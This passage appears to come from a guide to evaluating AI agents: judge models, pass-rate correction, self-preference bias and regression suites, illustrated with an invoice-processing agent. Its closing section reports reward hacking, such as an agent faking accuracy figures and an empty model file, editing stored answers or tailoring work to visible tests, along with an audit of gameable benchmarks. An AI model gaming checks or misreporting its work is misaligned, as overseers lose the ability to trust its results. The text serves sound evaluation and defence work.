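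In *AI Evals*, Husain and Shankar recommend that most small and medium-sized companies give one expert the final say on quality, as a "benevolent dictator". This is quick and leaves no disagreements to settle, but it gives no sign if the expert's standard is unusual. In the medical study, the same replies would have scored 52% by one clinician's standard and 70% by the other's. That risk is often acceptable in a micro-evaluation, which only has to apply its user's own standard.

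When a company needs several raters, Husain and Shankar have them grade the same examples independently, calculate kappa and then discuss the examples on which they differ. For each disagreement, the raters look for a definition or rule that would have settled it, add it to the written standard and regrade the examples it affects. An expert settles any remaining disagreements. This process takes more time, and the final labels no longer show that competent people disagreed.

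The method of combining verdicts can also change the result. *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) mentions a judge model that agreed with at least one expert 83% of the time but with the majority of experts only 51% of the time. In the missing-information study, the third rater, Afrasyab, agreed with clinician O on 47 of the 50 replies, so the majority verdict mostly reproduced their shared standard.

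The remaining option is to replace the judgement with something a program can measure. In *Simplify your LLM Evals*, Ivan Leo describes having a model extract questions and answers from long transcripts of office hours. Each run took two to three minutes, and Leo had to read every extracted question to decide whether it was good. Leo switched to short invented transcripts, which took 30 seconds, and first checked whether the model found the expected number of questions. But four questions could be the wrong four. Leo then required the model to cite the numbered passages behind each question and calculated

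recall = (expected passages found) / (expected passages).

The check had changed from "Is this a good question?" to "Did the model find the right passage?" After about 30 minutes of using the new check, Leo had a much better prompt, and on real transcripts the model picked out passages that Leo agreed with.

Recall doesn't measure whether the question is well phrased or the answer correct. Extra questions don't lower it either. If a transcript has four expected passages and the model finds three of them but returns nine questions, recall is 75% despite the six extra questions. Leo's program also required an exact match, so a model that cited the right passage plus one extra line would get no credit for it.

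Other stand-ins have similar gaps:

| Judgement | Possible stand-in | What it loses |
|---|---|---|
| Is the letter polite? | It contains no word from a list of rude ones | Coldness and sarcasm |
| Is the summary complete? | It mentions five listed facts | Whether it explains how they are connected |
| Is the advice sound? | It cites the current rule | Whether the rule applies to this person |
| Does the message say what is missing? | It contains the words "order number" | Whether it asks for the number or merely mentions it |

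A stand-in for a quality can still be useful if its users remember that the two are different. *LLJ Cards* (2026) recommends documenting the quality of interest, the criteria used to measure it and the limitations of those criteria. It also warns against letting the abilities of the evaluation tool determine what a study measures.

### Building a judge model for messages to suppliers

The bookkeeper can make the judgement much easier by creating the defect on purpose. Starting from a complete invoice, the bookkeeper removes the order number and stores "order number" as the missing item. Two checks then decide the case:

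```
PASS only if both are true:
  the message asks for every item on the missing list
  the message asks for nothing that the invoice already gives
```

A word search would still wrongly fail "Which PO does this belong to?", which asks for the order number, and pass "Thank you for the order number", which doesn't. A judge model can handle both sentences, provided its verdicts match the bookkeeper's.

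Each judge should check for one kind of failure. Husain and Shankar say the most common mistake is making one judge check for too many kinds, and Yan has never seen a "God Evaluator" that covers five or ten qualities work well. When such a judge's verdict differs from a person's, it is hard to tell which quality it got wrong. The bookkeeper therefore builds one judge for omitted items and another for needless requests.

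An expert then labels examples for each judge. Husain and Shankar recommend 100 to 200 labels per type of failure, and Yan wants at least 50 to 100 failures among 200 or more examples. A good agent may not produce that many failures, so Yan generates more with smaller, weaker models. These models make mistakes that resemble those in real use, whereas a strong model asked to invent defects tends to make them too obvious or too subtle.

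The bookkeeper splits the labels into three sets. The *training set*, 10% to 20% of the total, supplies examples for the judge's instructions. The *development set*, 40% to 45%, is for finding disagreements and improving the instructions. The rest is the *test set*, which the bookkeeper leaves alone until the judge is finished. After many revisions, the judge may do better on the development examples than on new ones, and the bookkeeper can only detect this with unused examples. With 200 labels, the bookkeeper uses 20 for training, 90 for development and 90 for the test.

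The judge for omitted items gets the missing list and the message, but not the agent's full transcript, because irrelevant material can make a judge worse. It may answer "pass", "fail" or "unknown". Without "unknown", the judge would have to guess when, for example, the message refers to an attachment it can't see. The bookkeeper grades the "unknown" messages by hand and includes them in the pass rate, because dropping them would limit the rate to messages that were easy to judge.

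The judge can disagree with the labels because its instructions are vague, because it lacks information, or because the bookkeeper mislabelled the message. Husain and Shankar therefore advise reading some disagreements before using software that rewrites the judge's instructions.

### Correcting the judge's pass rate

On the test set, suppose the judge for omitted items passes 49 of the 50 good messages and fails 24 of the 40 bad ones. Let *s* be the share of good outputs that the judge passes and *t* the share of bad outputs that it fails:

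*s* = 49/50 = 0.98 and *t* = 24/40 = 0.60.

Statisticians call these the *sensitivity* and *specificity*, but people who count an error as the "positive" result swap the two names. The judge is right on 73 of the 90 messages, or 81%, but that figure doesn't show that it misses two in five bad messages.

The bookkeeper now runs the judge on 500 new messages, and it passes 80% of them. To work out how many are really good, call the observed pass rate *p* and the true one *θ*. The judge passes a share *s* of the good messages and, by mistake, a share 1 − *t* of the bad ones, so

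*p* = *sθ* + (1 − *t*)(1 − *θ*) = (*s* + *t* − 1)*θ* + (1 − *t*).

Solving for the true rate gives

*θ* = (*p* + *t* − 1) / (*s* + *t* − 1) = (0.80 + 0.60 − 1) / (0.98 + 0.60 − 1) = 0.40/0.58 ≈ 0.69.

The judge passed 80% of the messages, but the best estimate of the share that are good is 69%. If 69 of 100 messages are good, the judge passes about 68 of those and 12 of the 31 bad ones, which makes 80.

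*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (2026) describes this as a classic formula for estimating how common a condition is from an imperfect test, and cites Rogan and Gladen's work of 1978. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, show that the raw rate is too high when the true rate is below

(1 − *t*) / (2 − *s* − *t*)

and too low when it is above. For the bookkeeper's judge this threshold is 0.40/0.42, or 95%, so the raw rate flatters every agent except a nearly perfect one.

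The corrected figure is uncertain because the bookkeeper estimated *s* and *t* from a few dozen labels. With *n* new outputs, *g* good labelled ones and *b* bad labelled ones, its variance is approximately

[ *p*(1 − *p*)/*n* + (1 − *θ*)² × *t*(1 − *t*)/*b* + *θ*² × *s*(1 − *s*)/*g* ] / (*s* + *t* − 1)².

The 95% confidence interval, a range that should contain the true rate 95% of the time, runs from about 58% to 82% with the small-sample adjustments that Lee, Zeng and colleagues recommend. Even with a million new messages judged, the interval would still be about 20 percentage points wide, because only more labels can improve the estimates of *s* and *t*.

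If the bookkeeper had graded 90 randomly chosen new messages by hand, the result would have been accurate to about 10 points either way, slightly better than the judge's 12. The judge saves work only when the bookkeeper uses it again, for instance after each change to the agent's instructions. Lee, Zeng and colleagues make the same comparison for seven judge models on Chatbot Arena, where people vote for the better of two answers. Even with unlimited answers to judge, none of the models was accurate enough to make the corrected estimate more precise than using the same number of human labels to grade answers directly. On another benchmark, AlpacaEval, the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

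### When the correction breaks down

The formula divides by *s* + *t* − 1, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts are unrelated to quality. At 0, the corrected rate is undefined. Close to 0, the division greatly magnifies small errors. For example, if *s* = 0.6 and *t* = 0.5, an error of one percentage point in the observed rate moves the corrected rate by ten points.

An impossible result is another warning. If the bookkeeper's judge passed only 35% of a new batch, the formula would give a true rate of −9%. A judge that wrongly passes 40% of bad messages should pass about 40% of a batch even if every message in it is bad. Chance could explain a pass rate slightly below 40%, but a rate far below it means that the old values of *s* and *t* don't fit the new messages.

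The correction works even if the new batch has a different mix of good and bad outputs from the labelled set, but it assumes that the judge's error rate on each kind stays the same. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) depends on this assumption. Its judge, GPT-5.4, decided whether points from two reviewers of a scientific paper were similar, and was right on 61 of 70 similar pairs and 91 of 94 others. The researchers used those rates to correct its verdicts on 65,704 pairs, which is reasonable only if the 164 labelled pairs were typical. A new version of the judge, a change in its instructions or a drift in the expert's standard would each require measuring the rates again.

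The assumption is most dangerous when someone compares two models. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (Fiedler, 2026) used biology questions with known answers. Gemma 3 12B was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen 2.5 7B, but the raw verdicts of the judge, Mistral Large, put Gemma 12.7 points behind. The judge's *s* + *t* − 1 was 0.38 on Qwen's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma's. Correcting both models with the same error rates put Gemma 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded a tie.

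Using separate error rates for each model removed the false confidence, but the resulting interval ran from −64 to +53 points. PPI++, a method that starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to refine them, got the direction right but put the gap at about 15 points. On mathematics questions, where the models were nearly tied and the judge seemed similarly accurate on both, the shared correction still put Gemma 8.9 points behind. Fiedler therefore recommends measuring the judge separately on each model's outputs and making a weaker claim when the measurements look bad.

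Even a perfect correction fixes only the overall rate, so the bookkeeper would know that about 31% of the messages are bad but not which ones.

### How well judges do in practice

Some judge models agree with people almost as well as people agree with each other. In *EUDAIMONIA* (2026), the average kappa on a yes/no question about rule violations was 0.71 between a judge model and human raters, and 0.76 between pairs of humans. Across the 13 healthcare studies in *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare*, raw agreement between judges and experts ranged from 66% to 96%, with a median of 83%. But a judge can reach 81% agreement and still miss 40% of the failures, as the bookkeeper's judge did.

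False passes were the main problem in Afrasyab's study. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 failed only one of the 26 replies that clinician O had passed, but it passed 17 of the 24 that O had failed. That makes *s* = 0.96 and *t* = 0.29. With the more lenient clinician as the reference, *t* rises only to 0.40. If a bookkeeper used a judge like this, it would catch few of the agent's bad messages.

Adding judges may not help, because they can make the same mistakes. When all four of Afrasyab's judges passed a reply, O still failed it about a quarter of the time. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) tried to improve a panel of five judges by rewriting the criteria they disagreed about most. On news summaries, the judges then agreed with each other more, but their agreement with human experts didn't detectably change.

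A judge's verdict may also depend too little on the criterion. *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026) kept 1,000 health conversations and replies unchanged but reversed the criteria, so that each pass should have become a fail and vice versa. The verdict changed for only 16.8% of the replies written by the model Gemma and 32.2% of those written by the model LLaMA. Some of the reversed criteria, which a third model wrote, may have been imperfect, but that could hardly explain so few changes. The bookkeeper can easily run the same test by asking the judge to pass only messages that *leave out* a missing item.

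### Judges that favour their own model's outputs

A model may judge its own work more favourably than other judges do. A high rating of its own work is weak evidence of this, since the work may be good, so researchers compare different judges' verdicts on the same output. In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) had eight recent models answer 620 questions from doctors and then rank all eight answers to each question. Every model ranked its own answers higher than the other seven models did, by 1.22 places on average. The gap was 2.94 places for GPT-5.6 Sol and 0.32 for Qwen 3.8 27B.

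The judges saw the answers without the writers' names. Showing the names reduced the average gap slightly, from 1.24 to 1.15 places on the questions used for that comparison, so hiding them doesn't remove the gap. Removing the list of grading criteria also made little difference. The judges may prefer their own writing style.

However, rankings don't translate directly into pass/fail verdicts. GPT-5.6 Terra ranked its own answers 2.22 places higher than the other judges did, but scored them 0.75 points lower on a scale from 0 to 5. Ansari and colleagues had not finished the doctors' review of the answers, so the study shows that the judges differ but not which of them is right.

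*Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (Pombal, Rei and Martins, 2026) provides stronger evidence of this bias in pass/fail checks. The study used criteria that a program could verify, such as whether code passes a given test, and counted how often a judge model wrongly passed an output that failed. GPT-5 made this error about 20 times as often for its own code as for code from unrelated models, although such errors were rare because 97% of its verdicts were right overall. On simple instructions such as "no commas", nearly all of the 12 judges favoured their own outputs, but the effect was statistically clear for only two. Using a panel of judges from different developers reduced the bias but did not remove it.

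*CAREBench* (2026), a test of child-safety risks, however, found no strong pattern of leading models favouring models from their own families. Husain and Shankar consider it usually fine for the same model to do the work and judge it, as long as the judge agrees with human labels on a narrow question. This advice is sensible when testing a change to one agent's instructions, because a constant bias affects the results before and after in much the same way.

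Using a model as a judge is riskier when it is also one of the candidates. In Afrasyab's test, GPT-5.5 judged 14% of its own replies overconfident, but the rate was 30% by the verdicts of the other three judges. Using their verdicts instead of its own moved it from second place to third of four. Part of the gap arose because GPT-5.5 was lenient towards every model. The remaining advantage from judging itself was about ten percentage points, which could still have been chance with 50 conversations.

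Suppose the bookkeeper compares two agents that both write good messages 70% of the time, and one of them uses the same model as the judge. The judge passes 98% of good messages from either agent (*s* = 0.98), but it catches 60% of the other model's bad messages and only 40% of its own model's. The raw pass rates are then 81% and 87%. If the bookkeeper corrects both with *t* = 0.60, they become 70% and 80%, so the correction widens the false gap from 6 points to 10.

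To choose between two models, the bookkeeper should therefore use a judge from a third developer and label good and bad messages from each model. If *s* or *t* clearly differs between the two models, it is safer to compare them on messages the bookkeeper has graded by hand.

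## Adding a case for every new failure

lauriewired's third rule is to keep revising the set and to add a case whenever a model slips through. For the bookkeeper, that becomes a routine:

1. Read transcripts of the agent's real work.
2. In each one that went wrong, note the first error.
3. Group the notes into kinds of error, and count each kind.
4. Choose the kinds that deserve a test.
5. Write a case for each, plus a counterpart in which the agent should behave differently.
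6. Confirm that the old system fails the case and that the repaired one passes.

The repaired agent then goes back to work, and the reading starts again. A model gaming a check is also a reason to add a case, but catching it takes other methods.

### From transcripts to a list of errors

Husain and Shankar call the first three steps *error analysis*, and in *AI Evals* they rank it above every other part of evaluation. The reviewer writes free-form notes about anything that makes the result less useful, even if the model isn't to blame. In Husain and Shankar's example, a support agent tells a customer that an order has shipped but gives no tracking link, because nobody built that feature. The reviewer doesn't look for causes yet, which leaves time to read more transcripts. A language model can propose groups for the notes, but a person has to check the groups. The model might put "app crashes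 after login" and "login takes too long" under "login issues", although they need different fixes.

Noting only the first error saves time, because later errors often follow from it. This helps sort failures but doesn't establish their cause. Shen and colleagues, whose restarts showed how often readers blame the wrong step, also had a software engineer and Claude Opus 5.5 mark the first mistake in 30 failed runs under the same rules. The two agreed on only 15 of them.

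Practitioners' numbers for this work are rules of thumb. Husain and Shankar suggest starting with about 100 varied transcripts, reading at least the first 30 without a model's suggestions, and continuing until you stop finding new kinds of error. Anthropic considers 20 to 50 tasks enough at first because early changes to an agent tend to have large effects. Those tasks are finished cases, not transcripts to review, so the two figures don't conflict. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* starts with five to ten tasks taken from completed work.

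Simple arithmetic gives some support for sampling 100 transcripts. If an error affects 3% of jobs, a random sample of 30 has a 60% chance of including it at least once (1 − 0.97³⁰), and a sample of 100 has a 95% chance. If the error affects 1% of jobs, a sample of 100 has only a 63% chance.

Suppose the bookkeeper reads 100 transcripts and finds 24 with an error:

| First error | Transcripts | Already tested? |
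|---|---|---|
| Due date copied from an older message | 7 | yes |
| Message to supplier doesn't say what is missing | 6 | yes |
| Credit note entered as an invoice | 4 | no |
| Corrected invoice entered on top of the original | 3 | no |
| Duplicate invoice entered again | 2 | no |
| Errors seen only once | 2 | no |

Setting priorities requires looking at the money at stake in each kind of failure as well as the count. A credit note is a supplier's notice that the customer owes less, perhaps because some goods arrived damaged. If the agent enters a 150-euro credit note as an invoice, the ledger overstates the debt by 300 euros, because the agent has added 150 instead of subtracting it. Duplicate invoices are rarer, but paying one could cost the firm 1,240 euros.

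Husain and Shankar would first add anything missing from the instructions, and build a labour-intensive test only if the error persists. Labelling 100 or more examples for a judge model is wasted effort if one extra sentence in the prompt solves the problem. A ledger check takes almost no effort, so the bookkeeper can write one whether or not the prompt change works.

Deciding what to do about errors seen only once is harder. *ProbeAgent* (2026) tests a proposed explanation for a failure by using "sibling" tasks, which are new tasks that should trigger the same failure if the explanation is right. This takes a lot of computing, and only 119 of its 239 explanations reached that stage within the search budget. The bookkeeper can do a small version by hand. If the agent misread a Danish invoice, testing it on three more may show whether the language was the problem.

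### Confirming that a case catches the failure

A failed transcript already contains the new case's input and an example of a wrong answer. Edward Yang, who blogs as ezyang, builds the check from whatever showed that the output was wrong. Yang also looks for a model or prompt that passes, which helps expose mistakes in the check. Similarly, if a leading model fails a case in every one of many trials, Anthropic suspects a problem with the case before it suspects the model.

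The case must also fail on the faulty system and pass on the repaired one. *From Software History to Executable Regression Tasks* (2026) gives an example from the monitoring program Checkmk. One repair came with five tests, but four of them also passed on the faulty version, so only the fifth detected the fault.

With a language model, one fail followed by one pass is weak evidence that a repair worked. An agent that passes a case 70% of the time will fail the first trial and pass the second 21% of the time (0.3 × 0.7) even without a repair. The bookkeeper therefore runs each case ten times before the repair and ten times after it. Chawla and Koul checked that their replay tests still passed after harmless edits, as well as after the repair, and the bookkeeper can do the same by rewording the agent's instructions without changing their meaning.

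The older cases also need another run, because a repair can pass its own test and still break something else, as *Patch correctness in automated program repair* (2026) points out. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) had ten models carry out long chains of requests on software projects. For every model, the most common first failure in a chain was breaking something the request hadn't asked it to change, which accounted for 37% to 55% of first failures. Across all failures, the tests that broke usually covered work the agent had done for an earlier request. These results are for coding agents, but a bookkeeper who adds a rule about credit notes can also disrupt the handling of ordinary invoices.

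### Giving each case a counterpart

If every case rewards the same behaviour, an agent can pass by always behaving that way. Anthropic ran into this problem when it built tests of web search for its Claude chatbot. A set containing only questions that need a search would have favoured a model that searches for almost everything. The team therefore included questions Claude should look up, such as the weather, and questions it should answer from memory, such as "who founded Apple?". The team needed many rounds of changes to both the prompts and the tests to get the balance right.

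Unrequested actions also annoy people. In *OverAct* (2026), annotators looked at 100 episodes in which an agent had used more tools than the request needed. From the user's point of view, they judged 71.2% of the extra tool calls unwanted and 11.8% wanted.

The bookkeeper already has cases with unclear invoices, which the agent should query. An agent that queries every invoice would pass all of these cases and be useless, so the bookkeeper also needs cases with invoices the agent should not query. The best ones closely resemble an existing case but differ in the detail that should change the agent's behaviour, like Propel's matching questions about savings in Texas and California.

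The bookkeeper writes three new pairs. In each case, the ledger already shows invoice 2207 from Halden Paper for 1,240 euros, and the old entries must stay unchanged.

| Email from Halden Paper | What the agent must add to the ledger |
|---|---|
| **Credit note** for 150 euros for damaged paper | −150.00 |
| *Counterpart:* invoice for 150 euros, "payable by credit transfer" | +150.00 |
| **Corrected invoice** for 1,190 euros, marked "replaces 2207" | −1,240.00 to cancel 2207, then +1,190.00 |
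| *Counterpart:* new invoice for 1,190 euros, for the rest of the same order | +1,190.00 |
| **Duplicate** of invoice 2207 | nothing |
| *Counterpart:* invoice 2231 for 1,240 euros, for next month's delivery | +1,240.00 |

The earlier ledger check required exactly one new entry. That would be wrong for the corrected invoice, which needs two, and for the duplicate, which needs none. An agent that does nothing would pass the duplicate case but fail the corrected invoice case.

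To repair the agent, the bookkeeper adds three rules to its instructions. Credit notes are negative amounts, a corrected invoice cancels the one it replaces, and an invoice is a duplicate if the ledger already shows the same amount for the same supplier. The third rule is a mistake, as the counterpart reveals. The second repair compares invoice numbers instead of amounts. With invented results, the passes in ten trials might be:

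| Case | Old instructions | First repair | Second repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit note | 1 | 10 | 10 |
| Invoice mentioning a credit transfer | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Corrected invoice | 2 | 8 | 8 |
| New invoice for the same order | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Duplicate | 3 | 10 | 10 |
| New invoice for the same amount | 10 | **0** | 10 |

Without the last row, the first repair would have looked like a clear success, and the agent would have ignored every supplier who charges the same amount each month.

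### Capability and regression suites

Anthropic divides cases into two suites. A *capability suite* contains work the agent mostly can't do yet, so its pass rate starts low. A *regression suite* contains work the agent already does reliably, so its pass rate should stay close to 100%, and a drop suggests something has broken. When the agent starts to pass a capability case consistently, the case "graduates" to the regression suite.

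In the invoice example, five of the six new cases can go into the regression suite after the second repair. The corrected invoice stays in the capability suite because the agent still gets it wrong in two out of ten trials.

*Agentic Behavior Engineering* (2026) instead moves a case into the permanent regression suite as soon as developers merge the repair into the product. For safety rules, the agent must then pass every one of several repeated trials, since one forbidden action in five attempts is still a breach. Moving the case at once makes it hard to forget, but if the repair only mostly works, the suite will keep reporting failures.

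Even reliable cases cause some false alarms. If the agent passes each of 50 regression cases 98% of the time, and the results are independent, all 50 will pass in only 36% of full runs (0.98⁵⁰). When one case fails, the bookkeeper should run it several more times before undoing the latest change.

*Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends running the regression suite whenever the model, prompts, document search or documents change. A newer model may be better overall but still fail cases the older one passed, which researchers call a *negative flip*. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) tried to predict these flips from signals available when the model runs but found none that works everywhere, so the dependable way to find them is to rerun the old cases.

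### Keeping the suite up to date

A case can become wrong even if nobody edits it. If Halden Paper gets a new account number in the accounting program, the stored answer 4017 will make a correct agent fail. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises giving each test set an owner and retiring a case when the work it represents no longer exists or its check no longer reflects the current rules. Any change to a case's input, starting state, tools or check creates a new version, because an unrecorded edit could make the case easier and make an agent appear to have improved when it hasn't.

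It is less obvious what to do with a case that always passes. Husain and Shankar see this as a sign that the test has become less useful, and suggest making it harder, running it less often or retiring it. *Agentic Behavior Engineering* only adds regression cases when failures occur. It lets people retire an obsolete case after a review, but never drop a failing one so that a release can go ahead.

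Most of this disagreement can be resolved by considering what each check costs to run. Husain and Shankar would still run a cheap program that checks a saved contact after every change, even if it always passes. They would run an expensive judge model only every two weeks or so, or retire it. If the judge looks for leaks of confidential information, they would keep running it before each release, because even one leak would be serious. A case that always passes doesn't help you choose between two models that both pass it, but it can still reveal a negative flip. The bookkeeper's ledger checks are cheap enough to keep for as long as the answers are right.

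If running every case gets too expensive, the bookkeeper can take a case out of regular use without deleting it. *Agentic Synthesis against Counterexample-Supplemented Sketches* (2026) keeps a full archive of the accepted examples that led to a change in the rules, and a smaller selection for regular testing. A new example doesn't have to join the selection if an existing one covers the same rule.

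A capability suite stops being useful once the agent passes nearly everything. Anthropic mentions that Qodo, which makes code-review software, was at first unimpressed by Claude Opus 4.5 because its single-prompt tests missed the model's gains on longer tasks. Qodo then built new tests.

Every change to the suite also changes the meaning of its score. Suppose the agent passes 45 of 50 cases, or 90%. The bookkeeper adds ten new failures, and the pass rate falls to 45 out of 60, or 75%, although the agent hasn't changed. A repair then fixes seven of the ten, which raises the rate to 52 out of 60, or 87%. The agent is now better than it was when it scored 90%. If the bookkeeper next retires 20 cases that always pass, the rate drops again, to 32 out of 40, or 80%.

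*Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* recommends using the old and new versions of the suite side by side for a while, comparing results on the cases they share, and setting a new baseline for the revised suite. This requires running the old agent on the new cases, so its model and instructions must still be available. For longer periods, Husain and Shankar recommend also tracking a measure from outside the tests. For example, the bookkeeper could track the share of the agent's ledger entries that someone has to correct each month.

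### How choosing failures distorts the score

Yang adds a task to the personal benchmark only if a leading model failed it. This finds weaknesses efficiently, because Yang spends no effort on tasks that every model can do. Yang doesn't mind if models eventually pass everything, since that means they have become better at Yang's own work. But the resulting pass rate is easy to misread.

Suppose a model passes each of 40 tasks 70% of the time. In one run, it will fail about 12, and those become the new cases. On a rerun, the same model will pass about 8 of the 12 (0.7 × 12 = 8.4). Someone who changed the prompt between runs would see the pass rate on those 12 rise from zero to about 70% and might credit the change. Results chosen for being unusually bad tend to be better the next time, which statisticians call *regression to the mean*.

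More generally, if the model passes task *i* with probability *p*ᵢ,

expected number of cases added = Σ (1 − *p*ᵢ), and

expected number of these passed on a rerun = Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ).

A task that the model always passes or always fails adds nothing to the second sum, so the false improvement comes entirely from tasks with mixed results. Such tasks may be fairly rare. Shen and colleagues ran a coding agent eight times on each of 150 tasks, and it always passed 77 and never passed 28. Their figures imply that a single run would produce about 48 failures and that the unchanged agent would pass about 8 of those on a rerun, a false gain of 17 percentage points rather than 70.

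Other tests show very different amounts of variation between runs. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) ran models three times on 34 data-analysis tasks with right-or-wrong answers. Kimi K3 passed 82% of the tasks at least once but only 53% all three times. For GPT-6 Astra, the figures were 100% and 94%. *Noise Floor Audit for Agent Benchmarks* (2026) found much less variation in simple tool calls at temperature 0, the setting that makes a model's output vary least. Only 0.7% to 2.7% of the cases ever changed result on reruns. Small changes to the prompt's wording moved scores at least ten times as much, so varying the wording was a better use of trials than repeating the same prompt.

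To find out which situation applies, the bookkeeper can run a failed task five more times and add it only if the agent fails at least three of those runs. An agent that passes a task 70% of the time will fail at least three of five runs only 16% of the time, so about 2 of the 12 unlucky tasks would be added. A task that the agent passes 10% of the time would be added 99% of the time.

A strict rule of this kind suits a capability suite, but it doesn't justify ignoring a serious fault. An agent that pays duplicates three times in ten needs repairing, so the bookkeeper should add that case even though the rule would exclude it, and record its failure rate.

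Even after the extra trials, some of the added cases will have failed only by bad luck, so the starting score should come from fresh trials. Zhang and Long (2026) give an example of this problem in *What Does Skill Lift Actually Measure?*, which reanalyses a benchmark that runs coding agents with and without "skills", folders of extra instructions for a type of task. Each combination of agent and task had at most three trials per condition. In the combinations where a skill seemed to do harm, the pass rate fell by 56 percentage points on the trials used to pick them, but by only 10 points on trials kept out of the selection. Some of the harm may be real, but the first figure greatly exaggerated it.

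A suite built from one model's failures is unfair for ranking models, even with repeated trials. Suppose models A and B each get 160 of 200 tasks right every time, and their failures are unrelated. The bookkeeper has been using A, so the suite consists of A's 40 failures. A scores zero on it and B scores about 80%, although they are equally good. Yang also wants to use the suite to decide whether to switch when a new model appears, but a new model that is no better than the current one will look better on a list of the current one's failures.

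Phang, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair*, found this effect in practice. They used 18 models in turn to filter out easy test questions, and the rankings on the remaining questions could change considerably depending on which model did the filtering. In smaller experiments, questions that people had written to defeat a particular model hurt that model's performance most.

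The filtering also favoured questions on which human annotators disagreed. A micro-evaluation can collect doubtful cases in the same way, because no one can tell a false fail from a real one without reading it. If an agent gets 950 of 1,000 invoices right and the check wrongly rejects 2% of those, the list of failures will contain 50 real errors and 19 correct results. If every failure became a new case, more than a quarter of the new cases would mark correct work as wrong.

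The bookkeeper therefore compares models on a separate random sample, such as 40 of last quarter's invoices chosen without regard to how the agent handled them. The bookkeeper doesn't use these held-out cases to improve the instructions. The pass rate on them also estimates how often the agent gets ordinary work right, with a margin of error that depends on the sample size. A pass rate of 50% on a list of past failures doesn't mean that half of all invoices go wrong.

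Random selection also helps in choosing which transcripts to read. A search for transcripts that resemble known errors will mostly find more of those errors, so Husain and Shankar include some random transcripts in every batch.

### Rerunning old tests or generating new ones

Luu argues that computing time is usually better spent on new tests than on rerunning old failures. Luu spent about a decade at Centaur, a processor design company where around 1,000 machines ran tests day and night. About 80% of them generated and ran new tests, and the other 20% reran old ones. Luu reasons that a thousand different tests are more likely to find a bug than one test run a thousand times. By Luu's count, Centaur shipped less than one significant user-visible bug a year. It also employed as many test engineers as designers, so generated tests don't fully explain the low bug count.

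But Centaur generally kept every test that had found a bug permanently. The full collection took three months to run, so before submitting a change, engineers ran a much shorter list that took about ten minutes. Centaur used old tests to check whether known bugs had returned and new ones to look for bugs that nobody had seen.

Luu's comparison favours new tests slightly less when the system is a language model, because a second or third trial of a model shows how reliable it is, while repeating a test on an unchanged program often gives the same result. But the bookkeeper would almost certainly learn more from a new invoice than from a hundredth trial with the same one.

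A program can generate invoices with known answers fairly easily. It picks a supplier, an amount, a date and payment terms, writes an email from these values, and keeps them as the answer key. Making the emails varied enough is harder. Luu finds that language models write poor tests by default, and that even the random test generators they write miss basic situations unless a person explains how to vary the inputs. Husain and Shankar suggest listing the ways inputs differ and then combining them. With three document types, two currencies, three kinds of payment terms and two file formats, the bookkeeper would get 36 combinations, each of which can produce any number of invoices.

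Generated invoices still lack oddities the bookkeeper hasn't thought of. They also can't show how often an error occurs in real work, because the bookkeeper decides how many of each type to generate. After each change to the agent, the bookkeeper can run the stored regression cases first and then a fresh batch of generated invoices. Someone has to read each new failure before adding it as a case, just as one or two engineers at Centaur sorted real bugs from faults in the test generator.

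## When a model passes without doing the work

A pass gets much less attention than a failure, although it can be just as wrong. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (Thaman, 2026) describes an agent that had to prepare some data, train a small predictive model on it and report the model's accuracy. The visible checker only confirmed that the report contained three numbers and that a model file existed. The agent, which ran on DeepSeek-R1-Zero, read the checker's code, made up three plausible numbers and saved an empty file. It passed the visible check, and only a second grader, which repeated the calculation on hidden data, caught it.

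### Four events that are easy to confuse

A pass rate doesn't show how the model earned its passes. To find out, someone has to read the transcripts and decide what happened. The bookkeeper might find any of these:

| What happened | Example | What to repair |
|---|---|---|
| A weak check accepted honest wrong work | The agent entered the right amount under the wrong expense category, which no check covers | The check |
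| The model fitted its output to the visible cases | The agent could see earlier test emails, all for 1,240 euros, and entered that amount without opening the new attachment | The inputs |
| The model interfered with the grading | The agent edited the stored answer to match its own entry | The environment |
| The model found a valid solution that the author hadn't foreseen | For a corrected invoice, the agent entered −50.00 instead of cancelling 1,240.00 and entering 1,190.00 | Perhaps the check |

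An agent that picks the wrong category and still passes may have been trying to do the task, so this is an ordinary oracle error, which running the check on wrong answers can reveal. Copying an old amount or editing the stored answer is reward hacking.

The single entry of −50 euros leaves the right debt in the ledger, but it would fail the existing check, and a reader could easily mistake it for a trick. It would be wrong, though, if the firm has to record every invoice separately. Anthropic reports a similar case from τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations. Claude Opus 4.5 solved a flight-booking problem by finding a loophole in the airline's policy. It failed the test as written, although Anthropic considers its solution better for the customer. The loophole was in the airline's rules, not the grading, so this wasn't reward hacking. A real airline might still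 not want its agent to look for loopholes. Only the person responsible for the work can decide whether to accept such a solution.

Thaman divides the ways agents game evaluations into six kinds. An agent may find the answer in a nearby file, alter the grading, or skip a step and fake its result. It may also exploit the way the checker reads its output, tailor its work to the visible tests, or disrupt the evaluation to avoid a bad score. Most of these require tools and files. A model that only reads an email thread and returns four fields has far fewer ways to cheat, though it can still guess.

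### How common gaming is

Studies report rates from zero to more than three quarters, largely because they give models different opportunities and count different things.

For *Terminal Wrench*, Bercovich, Segal and colleagues (2026) audited 1,860 tasks from five popular public benchmarks in which agents work at a command line. They told Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4 to look for ways to pass without solving the task as intended. More than 40,000 trials produced 395 suspect tasks, and a second round of attacks confirmed that 331 of them, or 18% of all the tasks audited, could be gamed. In most of the successful attacks, the model wrote something that passed the tests but contained no real logic.

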